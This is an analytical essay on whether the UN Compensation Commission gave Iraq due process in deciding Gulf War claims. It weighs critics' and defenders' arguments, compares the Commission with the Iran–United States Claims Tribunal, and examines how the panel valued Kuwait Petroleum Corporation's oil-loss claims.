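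Members who opposed the funding replied that Iraq had qualified lawyers and enough money to pay them. Iraq did have government lawyers, but it also needed engineers and accountants to answer a claim for fighting hundreds of oil fires, and it was not allowed to spend the money it had. Claimants faced no such restriction, and the largest, the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation, used the international law firm Clifford Chance.

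Law Gazette's *Clifford Chance acts in multi-billion Gulf War claim win* reports that the firm also helped design the process for verifying claims. If so, the largest claimant's lawyers helped decide how the Commission would check claims, while Iraq had no part in that decision. The article doesn't explain what the work involved, however, and it may have been narrower than this suggests.

### Decisions without an appeal

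Neither Iraq nor a claimant could appeal, but the restriction was harder on Iraq. A claimant whose claim failed had at least presented its evidence and knew what the panel had seen. In most cases, Iraq first learned the details of a claim from the published report that decided it, when it was too late to object.

The Governing Council could have reduced this problem by letting Iraq and the claimant governments read a panel's recommendations before the vote. It considered the idea in June 1992 and rejected it as disruptive and likely to cause delay. A short comment period would have been much less burdensome than an appeal, and might have revealed factual mistakes while the panel could still correct them.

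The lack of review also applied to how a panel ran its proceedings. If the panel in the oil-fires case was wrong to refuse Iraq more time, no independent body could rule that it was. Iraq could complain only to the Governing Council, whose fifteen member governments would have to fault commissioners they had appointed.

### Secrecy towards Iraq and secrecy towards the public

Critics often call the Commission secretive, a charge that covers two complaints. The Commission kept evidence from Iraq, which had to pay, and it kept meetings and documents from the public. These practices need different justifications. In commercial arbitration, hearings are usually closed to the public, but both sides see the evidence. The Commission did almost the reverse. It published the panels' reasons but withheld most of the evidence from Iraq.

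The clearest case of secrecy towards Iraq involved panels' questions to claimants. The answers often contained further evidence for the claim, yet the Commission treated them as strictly confidential. During the first environmental claims, some staff lawyers sent such answers to Iraq. Their managers severely reprimanded them and told them not to do it again, according to one of the lawyers involved. Protecting business secrets or personal details does not justify such a broad rule, since the Commission could have removed this information and sent Iraq the rest.

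Outsiders could not attend the Governing Council's working meetings or read the article 16 reports. In early 2003 a Kuwaiti official warned a closed meeting that stopping compensation payments would damage the UN's credibility. The public learned what he said only because Reuters obtained a copy of his speech. This secrecy made the Commission hard to supervise, but it did less direct harm to Iraq's defence, because Iraq's delegates could speak to the Governing Council and its members.

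Environmental groups and other non-governmental organisations had no role. The main argument for excluding them was that the Commission was quasi-judicial, so only the parties to a dispute should have a say, if anyone did. That is hard to reconcile with the argument, made by members who wanted to limit Iraq's role, that the proceedings were not adversarial and gave Iraq, the respondent, no basic right of defence.

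### Three reasons for due process

These complaints assume that Iraq should have had due process, but people disagree about what due process is for. Devika Hovell, an international lawyer at the London School of Economics, gives three answers in *Due process in the United Nations* (2016). The first, which is instrumentalist, is that a fair procedure helps the decision-maker get the facts right. The second, which she calls dignitarian, is that people affected by a decision deserve respect and a voice, even if hearing them would not change the result. The third is that fair procedures serve the wider public interest. Hovell argues that the choice of procedure depends on which of these values matters most in the setting. For instance, an appeal may improve accuracy without giving a voice to anyone new.

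Hovell applied these ideas to UN asset freezes and to the cholera epidemic that followed the arrival of UN peacekeepers in Haiti in 2010. Gordon, a professor of social ethics at Loyola University Chicago, applied them to the Commission and concluded that it failed on all three grounds.

Gordon's argument about accuracy is the strongest. She writes that without Iraq's participation, it was uncertain whether Iraq's acts had caused a particular loss and how large the loss was. This identifies a real weakness, though it does not prove that the awards were too high, since panels and their experts also tested the claims. A panel can check an invoice for consistency without discovering that the customer had already paid it, which the customer would know.

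On the second ground, Gordon argues that Iraq had a great deal at stake and no adequate representation. The UN's oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy humanitarian goods, barely covered the population's basic needs even at full capacity, yet part of its revenue went to compensation. But the people affected were ordinary Iraqis, and the government that wanted a hearing was Saddam Hussein's dictatorship. Hearing that government would have respected Iraq as a state, but it may not have given Iraqis a voice.

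Gordon bases the public-interest argument on the same hardship, but the link to procedure is weaker here. The Security Council set the share of oil revenue that went to the compensation fund, so a fairer claims procedure would not by itself have left more money for food and medicine in 1997, though it might have reduced Iraq's total debt and shortened the years of payment. Hovell's concern with the UN's authority is a better basis for the third ground. She argues that denying due process has weakened that authority in the cases she studied, and a compensation body also needs outsiders to trust its decisions.

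### Why the size of the claim matters

Gordon treats the Commission's claims as one group, although the case for a hearing varies greatly between them. The average award was about $3,700 in category A, for people who had to leave Iraq or Kuwait; about $324,000 in category D, for larger individual losses; and about $321 million in the oil sector.

The complaint that Iraq received no individual notice is weak for the smallest claims. Some members of the Governing Council argued that Iraq had nothing useful to say about how a particular person had been displaced, injured or killed. They were probably right in most cases, and exchanging papers over a fixed payment of $2,500 could easily have cost more than the payment. Chung (2005), in *The United Nations Compensation Commission and the Balancing of Rights*, treats the problem as balancing Iraq's rights against those of individual claimants.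 Delay would have harmed people who had lost homes and jobs, and a claimant with relatives still in Iraq might not have wanted the Iraqi government to know their name.

But Iraq could have commented usefully on the rules for these claims. It could have questioned the assumption that the invasion caused every departure, or asked to see how the Commission tested samples and looked for duplicates. One hearing on such questions could have covered hundreds of thousands of claims, much as one response could cover the Egyptian workers. Schneider's complaints about notice and evidence are therefore much stronger if they concern the method and a sample of files than if they mean Iraq should have received every file.

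The complaints about evidence, hearings and legal funding are strongest for corporate and government claims, because Iraq could feasibly have answered these claims and its answers were likely to be informative. There were only about 7,000 of them, but they received most of the money. The claimants could afford lawyers. Iraq was often the other party to the contract, so it might have had records that would confirm or contradict the claim.

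Some of these decisions also affected many other claims. In July 1998, the Governing Council approved awards of more than $187 million to four companies. Alford (1998), in *UN Commission Awards $187 Million Against Iraq*, explains that the Commission had chosen these claims as the first of several test cases, which would help decide the claims of about 7,000 other companies seeking a total of $82 billion. A respondent absent from a test case cannot argue a point that the panels may then apply thousands of times. A full hearing in a few such cases would have added little delay to the programme.

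Category D falls in between. Its claimants were individuals, many without a large company's resources, but they sought enough money to justify more than a summary. Written notice and a chance to comment on the documents would have been reasonable for these claims, even if a hearing for each of the nearly 12,000 claimants was not.

### Did powerful states want secrecy or speed?

Gordon goes further and argues that the lack of due process was "not incidental". In her account, it let powerful states conceal their actions and avoid responsibility for them. She thinks the problem was a lack of political will, and that a better theory of due process would not have solved it.

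Her evidence comes mostly from another body, the Security Council's sanctions committee, which decided what Iraq could import. That committee met in private, did not let Iraq attend and regularly gave its minutes only to the permanent members. The United States and the United Kingdom used it to block billions of dollars' worth of goods. When the press reported that the United States was holding up children's vaccines, the embarrassed US government sought a procedure in which the whole committee would adopt the American list of blocked goods, which would have hidden the American role and shielded the government from criticism.

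The Commission published the panel reports on which its awards rested, whereas a single member of the sanctions committee could block a shipment without giving public reasons. Gordon offers no case from the Commission that resembles the vaccines. In *Reparationszahlungen im UN-Sicherheitsrat*, a German-language article on the Commission's procedures, Becker argues that dividing the work between member states and quasi-independent experts helped keep the states from capturing the process. The states may still have wanted to keep Iraq out, but Becker's argument counts against the idea that they wanted secrecy so that they could decide the claims themselves.

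There is also good evidence that members wanted speed. In 1992, some of them argued that involving Iraq would delay payments. The slow Iran–United States Claims Tribunal was already a warning to them, and it eventually spent nearly twenty years on some of its roughly 3,100 claims, by Timmis's count. McGovern lists a "speedy, fair, and efficient" evaluation of claims as the Commission's first goal. Heiskanen, who worked in the Commission's legal service, and O'Brien (1998) described increasing pressure on it to finish its work faster. The rules also denied claimants an appeal, which makes sense as a way to save time but not as a way to punish Iraq.

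Speed is a convincing reason for refusing individual hearings in categories A, B and C, but a poor one for hiding the name of a government or an oil company, since adding the name to a report would have taken no time. Nor does it fully explain why the Governing Council dropped the plan to send Iraq the documents in large claims. Those claims came later in the queue, so Iraq could have used its 180 days while the Commission was dealing with the small ones.

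The better explanation for the large claims is that several governments, not only the powerful ones, wanted to limit Iraq's defence. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the other neighbouring states with environmental claims also favoured secrecy and opposed due process for Iraq. They stood to receive the money, so they had an interest in Iraq knowing little about their claims. De Silva observes in *Reflections on the United Nations Compensation Commission experience* that a changing political climate affected the Commission's work. The American objection to the 1992 draft shows that Washington wanted a smaller role for Iraq, but it does not show whether the main reason was delay, punishment or the protection of allies' claims.

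Hovell (2016), in *The Idea of Global Public Law*, replied to Gordon and other critics. She agreed that the UN's failures of accountability are political in origin, but argued that lawyers still have a role. To show what happens without agreed principles, she cited the ombudsperson who reviews complaints from people on a UN sanctions list. Establishing the office took more than a decade, and it covered only one of thirteen sanctions regimes. Similarly, the Governing Council took almost five years to grant Iraq's request for a funded defence, and by then panels had already decided many of the large claims.

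## The defence: compensating victims is administration, not a trial

The Commission's defenders think most of these complaints wrongly hold it to the standards of a court. John Crook drew attention to the distinction in the title of a 1995 essay, "The UNCC and its Critics: Is Iraq Entitled to Judicial Due Process?" A court decides a dispute between parties, and each party has a right to answer the other. In the defenders' view, the Commission had no such dispute to decide, because the Security Council had already held Iraq responsible. It only had to work out who had lost what and send them money. David Caron, one of the three commissioners on the corporate panel appointed in 1996, and Brian Morris subtitled their 2002 article on the Commission "Practical Justice, Not Retribution".

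Wooldridge and Elias (2003), in *Humanitarian considerations in the work of the United Nations Compensation Commission*, explain how this view shaped the procedure. The Commission had to treat an extraordinary number of claims fairly while still paying deserving claimants promptly. It therefore used an inquisitorial procedure, in which the panels investigated the claims themselves and both the claimants and Iraq had a smaller role than they would have had in court.

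Nearly all of these writers had worked for the Commission or helped to create it. Alzamora had run it, and Wooldridge and Elias were on its staff, as was Michael Raboin, who wrote the main account of how the rules came about. Norbert Wühler headed its legal service from 1992 to 2000, according to his curriculum vitae, *Dr. Norbert Wühler*. They knew the files better than any outsider, but they were defending their own work, much as Schneider was arguing for his client.

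Calling the Commission administrative does not by itself explain why Iraq's role should have been so small. De Silva cites a growing body of scholarship on "global administrative law", under which international agencies should meet standards of transparency, participation and reasoned decision-making even though they are not courts. Alzamora himself asked the Governing Council not to exclude Iraq. The defenders therefore need more specific reasons, and they give four: that liability was settled, that defeated states had never had a hearing on individual claims, that investigators could do the work of an opposing party, and that delay would have hurt the poor.

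### What the Security Council had already decided

Some members of the Governing Council argued in 1992 that Iraq had no basic right of defence, because resolution 687 had already determined its liability. Alzamora similarly wrote that the Commission was a subsidiary organ of the Security Council, "with all the effects and consequences" of that status. One consequence was that a panel could not reopen what the Security Council had decided. Van Houtte and Yi write in *Due Process in International Mass Claims* that claimants did not have to prove Iraq's liability for the damage that resulted from the invasion.

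The administrative defence is a good answer to much of what Iraq wanted to say. Iraq used its responses to article 16 reports to attack the legality of the Commission. No panel could have accepted that attack, so hearings on whether Iraq should pay at all would have wasted time. Heiskanen and O'Brien (1998), in *UN Compensation Commission Panel Sets Precedents on Government Claims*, note that the panel on the first government claims avoided the constitutional question altogether.

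But a defendant that has lost on liability can normally still contest how much it owes. Courts often decide first whether a company is responsible for an accident and then how much it must pay, and the company's lawyers take part in both stages. The second stage may matter more to the company. Settled liability gave the Commission a reason to limit what Iraq could argue about, but not to stop it from arguing about amounts.

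### The lump-sum precedent

The defenders also appeal to history. McGovern, citing Crook, describes the traditional model of reparations as a lump sum that the defeated state paid and the victor distributed. The amount depended on how severely the victor wanted to punish the loser and how much the loser could pay. The distribution was usually political, and the beneficiaries varied considerably. The defeated state had no hearing on whether individual citizens of the victorious country had suffered the losses they claimed.

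By that standard Iraq did rather well. Independent panels examined the claims against it and cut them heavily, and the Commission published the panels' reasons. If international law had never entitled a defeated state to more than notice of what it owed, it is hard to see how a system with these checks could violate Iraq's rights.

History is less uniform than this suggests, since the Treaty of Versailles gave Germany an opportunity to be heard on the claims. A more serious problem is that the Commission did not use a lump sum. McGovern explains that it valued each claim separately, and the total of the awards became Iraq's debt. Under a lump sum, the payer's debt is fixed before anyone looks at the individual claims. If the government distributing the money then pays a dishonest claimant, honest claimants receive less, but the paying state owes no more. Under the Commission's system, an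 award of $1 million on a false claim added $1 million to what Iraq owed.

The defeated state's absence from the individual claims therefore did much less harm in the older system. The state needed a say on the total, and it sometimes got one by negotiating. Graefrath, the Commission's sharpest legal critic, wanted this kind of negotiated lump sum for Iraq. He and Crook drew opposite conclusions from the same history because Crook focused on who heard the individual claims and Graefrath on who agreed to the total.

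The Commission's designers had considered a single payment but did not believe anyone could determine the right amount accurately. That was a reasonable ground for valuing each claim on its merits. It also weakens the historical defence, because if the aim is accuracy, it makes sense to ask Iraq, which held many of the contracts and payment records.

Lump sums also protected the payer because victors usually considered what it could afford. The Security Council kept a version of this protection. In Resolution 687, it told the Secretary-General to consider the needs of Iraq's people and economy, and the country's capacity to pay, when he proposed the level of its contributions. The resulting 30 per cent ceiling limited how much Iraq had to pay in any one year, but not how much it could owe in total.

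### Investigators in place of an opponent

In an adversarial trial, the judge relies on each side to find the weaknesses in the other's case. If nobody speaks for the respondent, a weak claim may succeed because no one has tested it. The defenders reply that the Commission did not depend on an opponent to test claims. Van Houtte and Yi, citing Wühler, explain that the commissioners themselves were responsible for establishing the facts and seeking the information and documents they needed. Van Houtte served at the Commission from 1999 to 2002.

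The methods varied with the size of the claim. In category A, computers compared each claim with arrival and departure records from independent sources. In category C, statistical models predicted the normal range for each type of loss, and claims above that range received more scrutiny than claims within it. The panel for serious injuries and deaths consulted the head of an international society of disaster medicine. Accountants and loss adjusters helped check the corporate and government claims, and for the larger ones the panel sent the claimant detailed written questions.

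Heiskanen and O'Brien offer the best early evidence that this worked. In 1997 a panel of commissioners from Norway, Egypt and Italy reported on claims by eight governments, including those of Denmark, Nigeria and North Korea. It rejected parts of several claims because individuals had already claimed for the same losses in category C. It recommended about 49 per cent of the total sought, mostly for one strong claim in which Sri Lanka produced stolen Kuwaiti banknotes for the panel to inspect. Excluding that claim, the figure was about 25 per cent. Heiskanen and O'Brien conclude that limiting Iraq's participation "will not necessarily yield unfair results", and that the panel's approach undercuts much of the criticism from Graefrath and Garmise.

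That conclusion is fair but modest. The cuts show that the panel did not take governments at their word. But a government that expects cuts has a reason to ask for too much, so the cuts do not show that the remaining 25 per cent was the right amount. The Sri Lankan claim was also unusually easy to check, since the claimant could produce the proof. An unpaid invoice is harder to check, because an investigator cannot ask a ministry in Baghdad for proof of payment unless the ministry is allowed to know about the claim.

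Heiskanen and O'Brien also argue that the procedure restricted both sides. In many claims, the claimant had only one submission in which to prove its case. But the restrictions were not equal, because that submission contained the whole claim and its evidence, whereas Iraq usually commented on a summary that did not name the claimant.

An inquisitorial procedure does not require the respondent's absence either. In many European countries the judge takes the lead in gathering evidence, but the parties can still read the file and comment on it. Van Houtte and Yi use the European Convention on Human Rights as a yardstick, though they say that it did not apply to the Commission. Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, each party must be able to know and comment on the other's evidence. Van Houtte and Yi think that a mass claims programme has to adapt this standard, because a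 hearing for every claimant would be too slow and expensive. This justifies doing without most oral hearings, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the file of a large claim from the state that will pay it.

The argument for investigators also depends on their independence. Van Houtte and Yi count 59 commissioners from 40 countries, none from Iraq or Kuwait. Commissioners could not represent or advise a party on the claims process for two years after they left. Van Houtte and Yi argue that members of a temporary body have less reason to worry about reappointment than judges on short terms, because their jobs end with the programme. This partly answers Fox's worry about temporary posts, although the Commission lasted long enough for a commissioner to hope for a second panel.

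### Delay and the lesson of The Hague

The most influential argument in 1992 was about delay, and it came from experience with an earlier claims tribunal. After Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979 and took its staff hostage, the United States froze Iranian assets. The Algiers Accords of 1981 ended the crisis and created the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague to decide claims by each country and its citizens against the other. Iran had to keep a security account of $500 million to pay successful American claimants.

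The tribunal gave Iran almost everything that Iraq later lacked. Iran was a full party with the same standing as the United States. It helped to choose the judges, saw the evidence and answered it. The judges worked full time and discussed each case individually. Crook represented the American government at the tribunal for four years before he helped to create the Commission. Several of the Commission's senior staff had also worked there, including Wühler, for eight years.

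The table compares the two bodies. The tribunal's totals come from BIICL, and the number of small claims comes from a 2006 essay by Crook. Timmis gives a different total for the tribunal, nearer 3,100 claims.

| | Iran–United States Claims Tribunal | UN Compensation Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Created | 1981 | 1991 |
| Claims | About 4,000, including about 2,800 small ones | About 2.7 million |
| Awarded | More than $2.5 billion | $52.4 billion |
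| Respondent's role | Full party, with a share in choosing the judges | In most claims, written views on a summary |
| Which claims came first | Business and government claims | Small individual claims |
| Progress | Still at work after more than 26 years | All claims decided after 14 years |

Even if the tribunal had dealt with all 4,000 claims in its first 26 years, it would have averaged about 150 a year. At that rate, the Commission's claims would have taken more than 17,000 years. This calculation is crude, because a larger tribunal could have worked faster, but no realistic number of extra judges would have let it match the Commission's speed.

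Crook's main complaint was that this slowness hurt small claimants. The tribunal did not give priority to its 2,800 small claims, and he wrote that it "taught harsh lessons in fairness". It never worked through most of them. In 1990 the two governments settled the remaining small claims for a lump sum of $105 million, which an American agency divided among the claimants. In its first decision, the Commission's Governing Council instead classed the claims in categories A, B and C as urgent.

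The results support that choice. The first panel report came out in April 1994, and the Commission finished processing category B by December 1995, category A by October 1996 and category C by June 1999. A migrant worker who had lost a year's savings would have found it harder than an oil company to wait, and much harder to pay a lawyer to exchange briefs with Iraq.

But equal standing for Iran was only one cause of the tribunal's slowness. McGovern lists several other faults that the Commission's designers wanted to avoid. The tribunal had started with business and government claims. Each state appointed some of the judges, and the hostility between the two governments gave those judges a chance to obstruct. The tribunal also decided its cases one at a time, even when many had the same features. According to de Silva, the Americans also blamed delaying tactics by Iranian judges and lawyers.

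The Commission removed most of these causes without keeping claims secret from Iraq. It put small claims first and grouped similar ones, and its panels worked to deadlines. Iraq appointed no commissioners, so it could not have obstructed a panel from within. Giving Iraq the file of a large claim and a fixed number of days to comment would therefore not have turned the Commission into another Hague tribunal. Iraq might have filed long and irrelevant comments, but a panel could have ignored them once the deadline passed.

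The delays claimants faced in the 1990s also had more to do with a lack of money than with procedure. By 1998, as Owen reports, the Commission had processed 2.4 million of its 2.6 million claims but had paid only a small part of what it had approved. The Secretary-General had expected Iraq's oil exports to reach $21 billion by 1993, which would have provided up to $6.3 billion a year for compensation. Because Iraq resisted the UN's terms, the first exports under the oil-for-food programme did not leave until December 1996. Many claimants therefore had approved awards but were waiting for the fund to have enough money to pay them.

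This strengthens the case for having given Iraq time to comment on the larger claims, which the Commission handled later anyway. It does not make the Governing Council's caution in 1992 unreasonable, because its members could not know how long the money would take to arrive.

### Chung and McGovern between the two sides

Some defenders of the procedure accept that Iraq had rights in it. Chung starts from the fact that neither the individual claimants nor the Iraqi government could supply a sufficient record of what had happened. Refugees had left their papers behind, and Iraq could hardly know what had been in each of their homes. With so little evidence on either side, an adversarial process would have favoured the side that did not have to prove its case.

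In Chung's view, two connected features protected both sides. The panels investigated instead of waiting for the parties to argue, and they used fact-finding reports by outsiders with no interest in the outcome. He concludes that any future commission for individual victims of war will need both. For these claims, his position is stronger than the argument from settled liability because it gives Iraq some protection even though it was absent. If a report shows that looters stripped a district of Kuwait City, it supports an honest claimant who lived there and helps expose a false claim from someone who did not.

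However, Chung wrote about individual victims, and his reasoning does not transfer easily to companies and governments. Many of them had kept copies of their contracts and accounts outside the war zone, and Iraq often had its own records. When both sides can produce evidence, a neutral report is a poor replacement for what they say, though it is still useful alongside it.

McGovern, himself one of the designers, concedes something more damaging to the defence when he describes the Commission as a system of "rough justice", meaning that it gave up some precision in individual cases to reach everyone in a reasonable time. Valuing one person's losses exactly may use up the time and money needed to value another's. Rough justice is therefore a kind of fairness to the whole group, though it can be unfair to a particular member.

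McGovern then asks whether rough justice damaged the Commission's legitimacy. He thinks the Governing Council gave the Commission the authority of the Security Council, the commissioners gave it independence, and the secretariat gave it an international staff without a policy role. But the Governing Council made political decisions about rough justice without input from Iraq, and the commissioners had to follow them. McGovern doubts that Iraq's absence changed the total Iraq paid, but he accepts that it probably affected the outcome of particular cases and that this undermined the Commission's legitimacy.

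The concession matters because the Commission decided individual cases. A defender can reply that errors in both directions cancel out over 2.7 million claims. That partly answers the concern for a state that pays the total, provided the errors do fall in both directions, but not for a company that had to pay for one large claim.

McGovern's survey of other programmes suggests that rough justice is easiest to accept when people don't blame anyone for the loss. He compared the Commission with American funds for people exposed to radiation, victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and many others. He found little consistency among them, except that programmes tended to pay everyone alike where people saw a loss as fate or a collective misfortune, and to value each loss individually where they saw someone to blame. The Commission did some of both. Its fixed payments to people who left Kuwait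 resemble welfare payments, while an award of hundreds of millions to one company is closer to a judgment against someone.

McGovern also thinks that transparent proceedings did more than almost anything else to make the Commission legitimate. De Silva, who otherwise agrees with his analysis of its structure, rejects the description of the proceedings as transparent. They may have had different documents in mind, since the panels' reports were public while the article 16 reports and the evidence were not. Andrea Gattini, in a 2002 article, was more favourable than de Silva, arguing that the article 16 reports and the steps particular panels took to involve Iraq together gave it adequate due process. His defence is strongest for the panels that took such steps, but most did not.

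### What settled liability left open

The weakest part of the defence is its claim that the Security Council had settled everything important. Resolution 687 made Iraq liable for "direct" losses without saying which losses were direct. Embargo losses did not qualify, but many businesses had suffered from both the embargo and the invasion, so commissioners had to decide how much of a loss to attribute to each. The panel on the first government claims supported one of its conclusions with an old case from Samoa, in which the United States and the United Kingdom had admitted that if a bombardment drove people from a house and others then looted it, the military action could count as the cause. A lawyer for Iraq might have argued that the looters were the cause, or that the Samoan case was a poor guide to Kuwait, but in most claims nobody was there to make such an argument.

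The Egyptian workers' claims show how much could depend on these questions. They concerned pay for work done before the invasion, so the panel had to separate war losses from older debts. Egypt's central bank sought more than $490 million, and the panel awarded about $84 million to some 223,000 workers. Iraq had accepted liability in 1991, but that could not establish which figure was more accurate.

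The value of claims was just as open to dispute. The Governing Council required companies, governments and individuals with large claims to provide more evidence than the reasonable minimum it asked of small claimants. Panels still awarded these claimants far less than they asked for, so the amount was the main dispute in many of the claims that cost Iraq most.

Some losses were claimed twice. A government might claim for money it had paid to its citizens while the same citizens claimed for the original loss. The panel on the first government claims caught some of these cases, and years later the Commission found tens of thousands of duplicate or excessive awards. Deciding whether Iraq was liable for a loss would not reveal a duplicate, because Iraq may have been liable for the loss but owed nothing on the second claim.

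The defenders can answer that panels examined causation, value and duplication in every claim large enough to justify it. But the defence then depends on the panels' investigations and no longer on settled liability, and in most of those claims the panels decided what Iraq owed without showing Iraq the evidence.

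## Whether Iraq's absence changed what it had to pay

If panels awarded too much because Iraq was not there to object, Iraq paid more than it owed. The best evidence against this is that the Commission awarded only about 15 per cent of the $352.5 billion claimed, so it was clearly not approving whatever claimants requested.

McGovern's figure of roughly 15 per cent is the share of the money claimed that panels recommended paying. By number, about 57 per cent of claims succeeded. The share by value is low in large part because some very large government claims mostly failed. *UNCC Rejects Kuwait's $87Bn Claim But Approves $2.3Bn Compensation Payment* (2003), from the energy newsletter Middle East Economic Survey, reports that in June 2003 the Commission rejected most of Kuwait's largest claim, which was for $86.7 billion. Governments also sought $84 billion for environmental damage and received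 $5.2 billion. Together these claims made up almost half of the total sought. Without them, the Commission awarded about 26 per cent of the money claimed.

Heavy cuts to claims are still poor evidence that the panels reached the right amounts. Suppose a company lost $10 million but claimed $100 million. After an 85 per cent cut, it would still receive $15 million, which is $5 million more than it lost. Another company might have lost $10 million and claimed exactly that, but found documents for only $4 million. A panel that awarded $4 million would have cut the claim by 60 per cent and left the company $6 million short. An award is accurate if it matches the loss, so judging accuracy requires looking at how a panel valued a particular loss.

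### How the panel valued Kuwait's lost oil

The most important case is the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation's. In two claims, the state oil company sought $14.97 billion for oil it could not produce and sell, and $6.64 billion for oil that burned or spilled after Iraqi forces blew up its wells in February 1991. The panel recommended $15.92 billion for the two, and Iraq lobbied hard against it, according to MEES's *UNCC Heads For Vote Over Kuwaiti Compensation Claim* (2000). The Governing Council approved the sum in 2000, with a political bargain to ease the decision. The sum was 30 per cent of everything the Commission awarded.

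The UN Compensation Commission's *Report and recommendations made by the Panel of Commissioners* (2000) explains the calculation for lost production and sales. The panel estimated what the company would have earned without the invasion, then subtracted what it did earn and the costs it saved:

1. **Volume.** Kuwait's quota from OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, was 1.5 million barrels a day. Over the 852 days from 2 August 1990 to 30 November 1992, that comes to 1,278 million barrels. The panel took off 111 million barrels for another company that produced under the same quota, and 332 million that the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation had in fact produced. This left 835 million barrels.
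2. **Products.** Refined products sell for more than crude oil. The panel accepted that the company would have refined 659 million barrels in Kuwait and sold the rest of its output as crude.
3. **Price.** The invasion drove up the price of oil, so using actual prices would have let Kuwait profit from the crisis. For the first six months, the company used an estimate of $13.90 a barrel for its crude, close to the price in July 1990. After that it used actual prices, with a forecast for early 1994.
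4. **Costs.** The company had saved money by not pumping and refining the oil, and the panel deducted $2.28 billion for this.

The table shows how little the panel changed, in rounded figures.

| Item | Claimed ($ million) | Recommended ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | 3,555 | 3,504 |
| Refined products | 11,900 | 11,633 |
| Gas products | 860 | 858 |
| Refining profits lost from December 1992 to June 1994 | 1,032 | 1,032 |
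| Costs saved | −2,374 | −2,276 |
| Total | 14,973 | 14,750 |

The panel made its largest cut, $267 million, because the company could not prove that it would have refined 47 million barrels abroad, as it said. Overall the panel reduced the claim by 1.5 per cent. The other companies in category E received about 18 per cent of what they asked for.

The panel made only a small cut, but it had examined the claim at length. The company's first filing contained almost no financial records, and the panel spent more than a year demanding them, visiting sites and interviewing witnesses. The claim was also cautious in places. Kuwait had produced 1.8 million barrels a day in 1989, well above its quota, so the company could have argued for a much larger volume.

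### What Iraq argued

Iraq took part in this case, which led to the Commission's largest award. The panel classed the claims as unusually large or complex, sent Iraq the company's documents and invited it to reply. It also let Iraq comment on the panel's questions to the company. At a hearing on 14 December 1999, Iraq wasted its best opportunity to contest the claims by speaking only about matters such as the Commission's powers and procedures. The panel had expressly asked Iraq to address the claims, so it recorded its disappointment and closed the hearing.

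Its written replies were more useful. Iraq argued that:

- coalition bombing had damaged the oilfields;
- Kuwait had managed the repairs badly, which prolonged its losses;
- Kuwait had sold extra oil after the war because Iraq was off the market;
- the company's foreign subsidiaries had profited from the rise in prices;
- the price of $13.90 was too high, because the market had been oversupplied before the invasion.

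The panel rejected the argument about bombing because a panel had already held Iraq responsible for the damage in the 1996 case about the cost of putting out the oil fires. Iraq had walked out of the hearing in that case. The claim was $951 million, according to the United Nations text of the 1996 report, but the finding settled the question for claims more than twenty times as large. Iraq would probably have lost anyway, because the Governing Council's criteria made it liable for losses from military operations by either side.

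The dispute about price involved less money than one might expect, because the estimated price covered only six months. Kuwait would have produced at most 275 million barrels in that time, so each dollar off the price was worth at most $275 million. The panel also asked for the subsidiaries' accounts and found no hidden profits.

Iraq's argument about extra sales mattered far more. The panel agreed that it should consider deducting any windfall that the invasion had caused. Kuwait's output had risen from 1.8 million barrels a day in 1989 to 2.03 million in 1994. But with the help of a consulting firm, the panel found that Kuwait's average share of OPEC's output from 1991 to 1998 was no higher than before the invasion, and it concluded that there was no windfall to deduct.

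Starting the average in 1991 weakens this comparison. It includes the months when Kuwait's wells were on fire, and the company did not return to its earlier rate of production until December 1992. Two years of very low output lower the average and could hide a larger share in later years. An average starting in 1993 would have been a better test.

An economist working for Iraq could have pointed this out, but only after seeing the analysis. Schneider, Iraq's lawyer, complained in an article on Global Policy Forum's website that Iraq paid the experts' fees yet "cannot even consult the experts' findings". If that was true in this case, Iraq could answer the company's figures but not the study that defeated its most valuable argument.

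### Stauffer's $12 billion

Thomas Stauffer, an outside consultant who had taught energy economics at Harvard and Georgetown and worked on many large oil arbitrations, attacked the award in MEES in January 2001. Gordon reports that Stauffer (2001), in *Critical Review of UNCC Award For Lost Production And Lost Reserves*, put the overstatement at $12 billion or more, which would make Kuwait's real loss less than $4 billion. That August, Loftis (2001) took the opposite view in the same newsletter, in *When $15.9Bn Is About What You'd Expect*. Loftis was hardly neutral, since he had led the secretariat team that handled the claims.

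Gordon gives Stauffer's figure without the reasoning behind it, but the title of Stauffer's paper pairs lost production with lost reserves, and the treatment of oil in the ground could account for an error on this scale. If Kuwait could still pump and sell the 835 million barrels later, its sales were only delayed, and its loss was much smaller than the full sale price. The company answered that the oil no longer existed, because the fires and spills had destroyed at least that much. The panel agreed and deducted nothing for oil left in the ground.

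The panel's logic is sound up to a point. Without the invasion, Kuwait would have sold 835 million barrels and had that much less oil in its fields. After the fires, it had at least that much less oil but no money from sales. The difference is the full revenue from those barrels minus the cost of producing them.

However, this assumes that Kuwait did not later make up the lost sales by pumping more than it would have in peacetime. If it did, it recovered much of the money within a few years. Kuwait would then miss the destroyed oil only when its fields began to run low, which Iraq thought was decades away, and a loss that far in the future is worth little today. The loss could therefore have been overstated by several billion dollars, depending on the windfall question, where the panel's test was weak.

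Stauffer's figure of $12 billion looks high on a rough calculation, though a smaller error would still have been expensive. In 1994 Kuwait produced 530,000 barrels a day more than the 1.5 million that the company had used as its peacetime output. At $13.90 a barrel, the extra oil was worth about $2.7 billion a year before costs, so it would take four or five such years to reach $12 billion. But if Kuwait would have kept producing 1.8 million barrels a day, as it did in 1989, the excess was only 230,000 barrels a day and it would take about ten years. Demand for oil was growing anyway, so only the part of the excess that resulted from Iraq's absence from the oil market should count.

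### The claim for burned oil

The company's other claim is better evidence of what a respondent can contribute. The explosions had destroyed the meters on the wells, so nobody had measured how much oil escaped. The company hired five engineering firms to estimate the amount with computer models of its oilfields. The firms built each model from what they knew about the rock and adjusted it until it reproduced the field's past production. Then they used it to predict how much oil would have flowed from the damaged wells.

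The firms arrived at 1,255.5 million barrels. The company had already counted 839 million of these in its claim for lost production, and it asked for $6.64 billion for the remaining 417 million. At first it did not submit the modelling reports, which it considered confidential.

Iraq's reply covered the accounting, the engineering and the economics. It argued that such models were badly suited to measuring flow over a few months, and that other methods would better reflect the wells' physical limits on flow. It also pointed out that Kuwait could not have sold so much more oil without lowering the price. The panel called the reply a great help, according to the UN Compensation Commission, and accepted that Iraq's concerns about the evidence were legitimate. It demanded the missing documents and hired its own modelling experts. It also asked for an investigation into whether damaged wellheads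 had restricted the flow, which was close to Iraq's point about the wells' limits.

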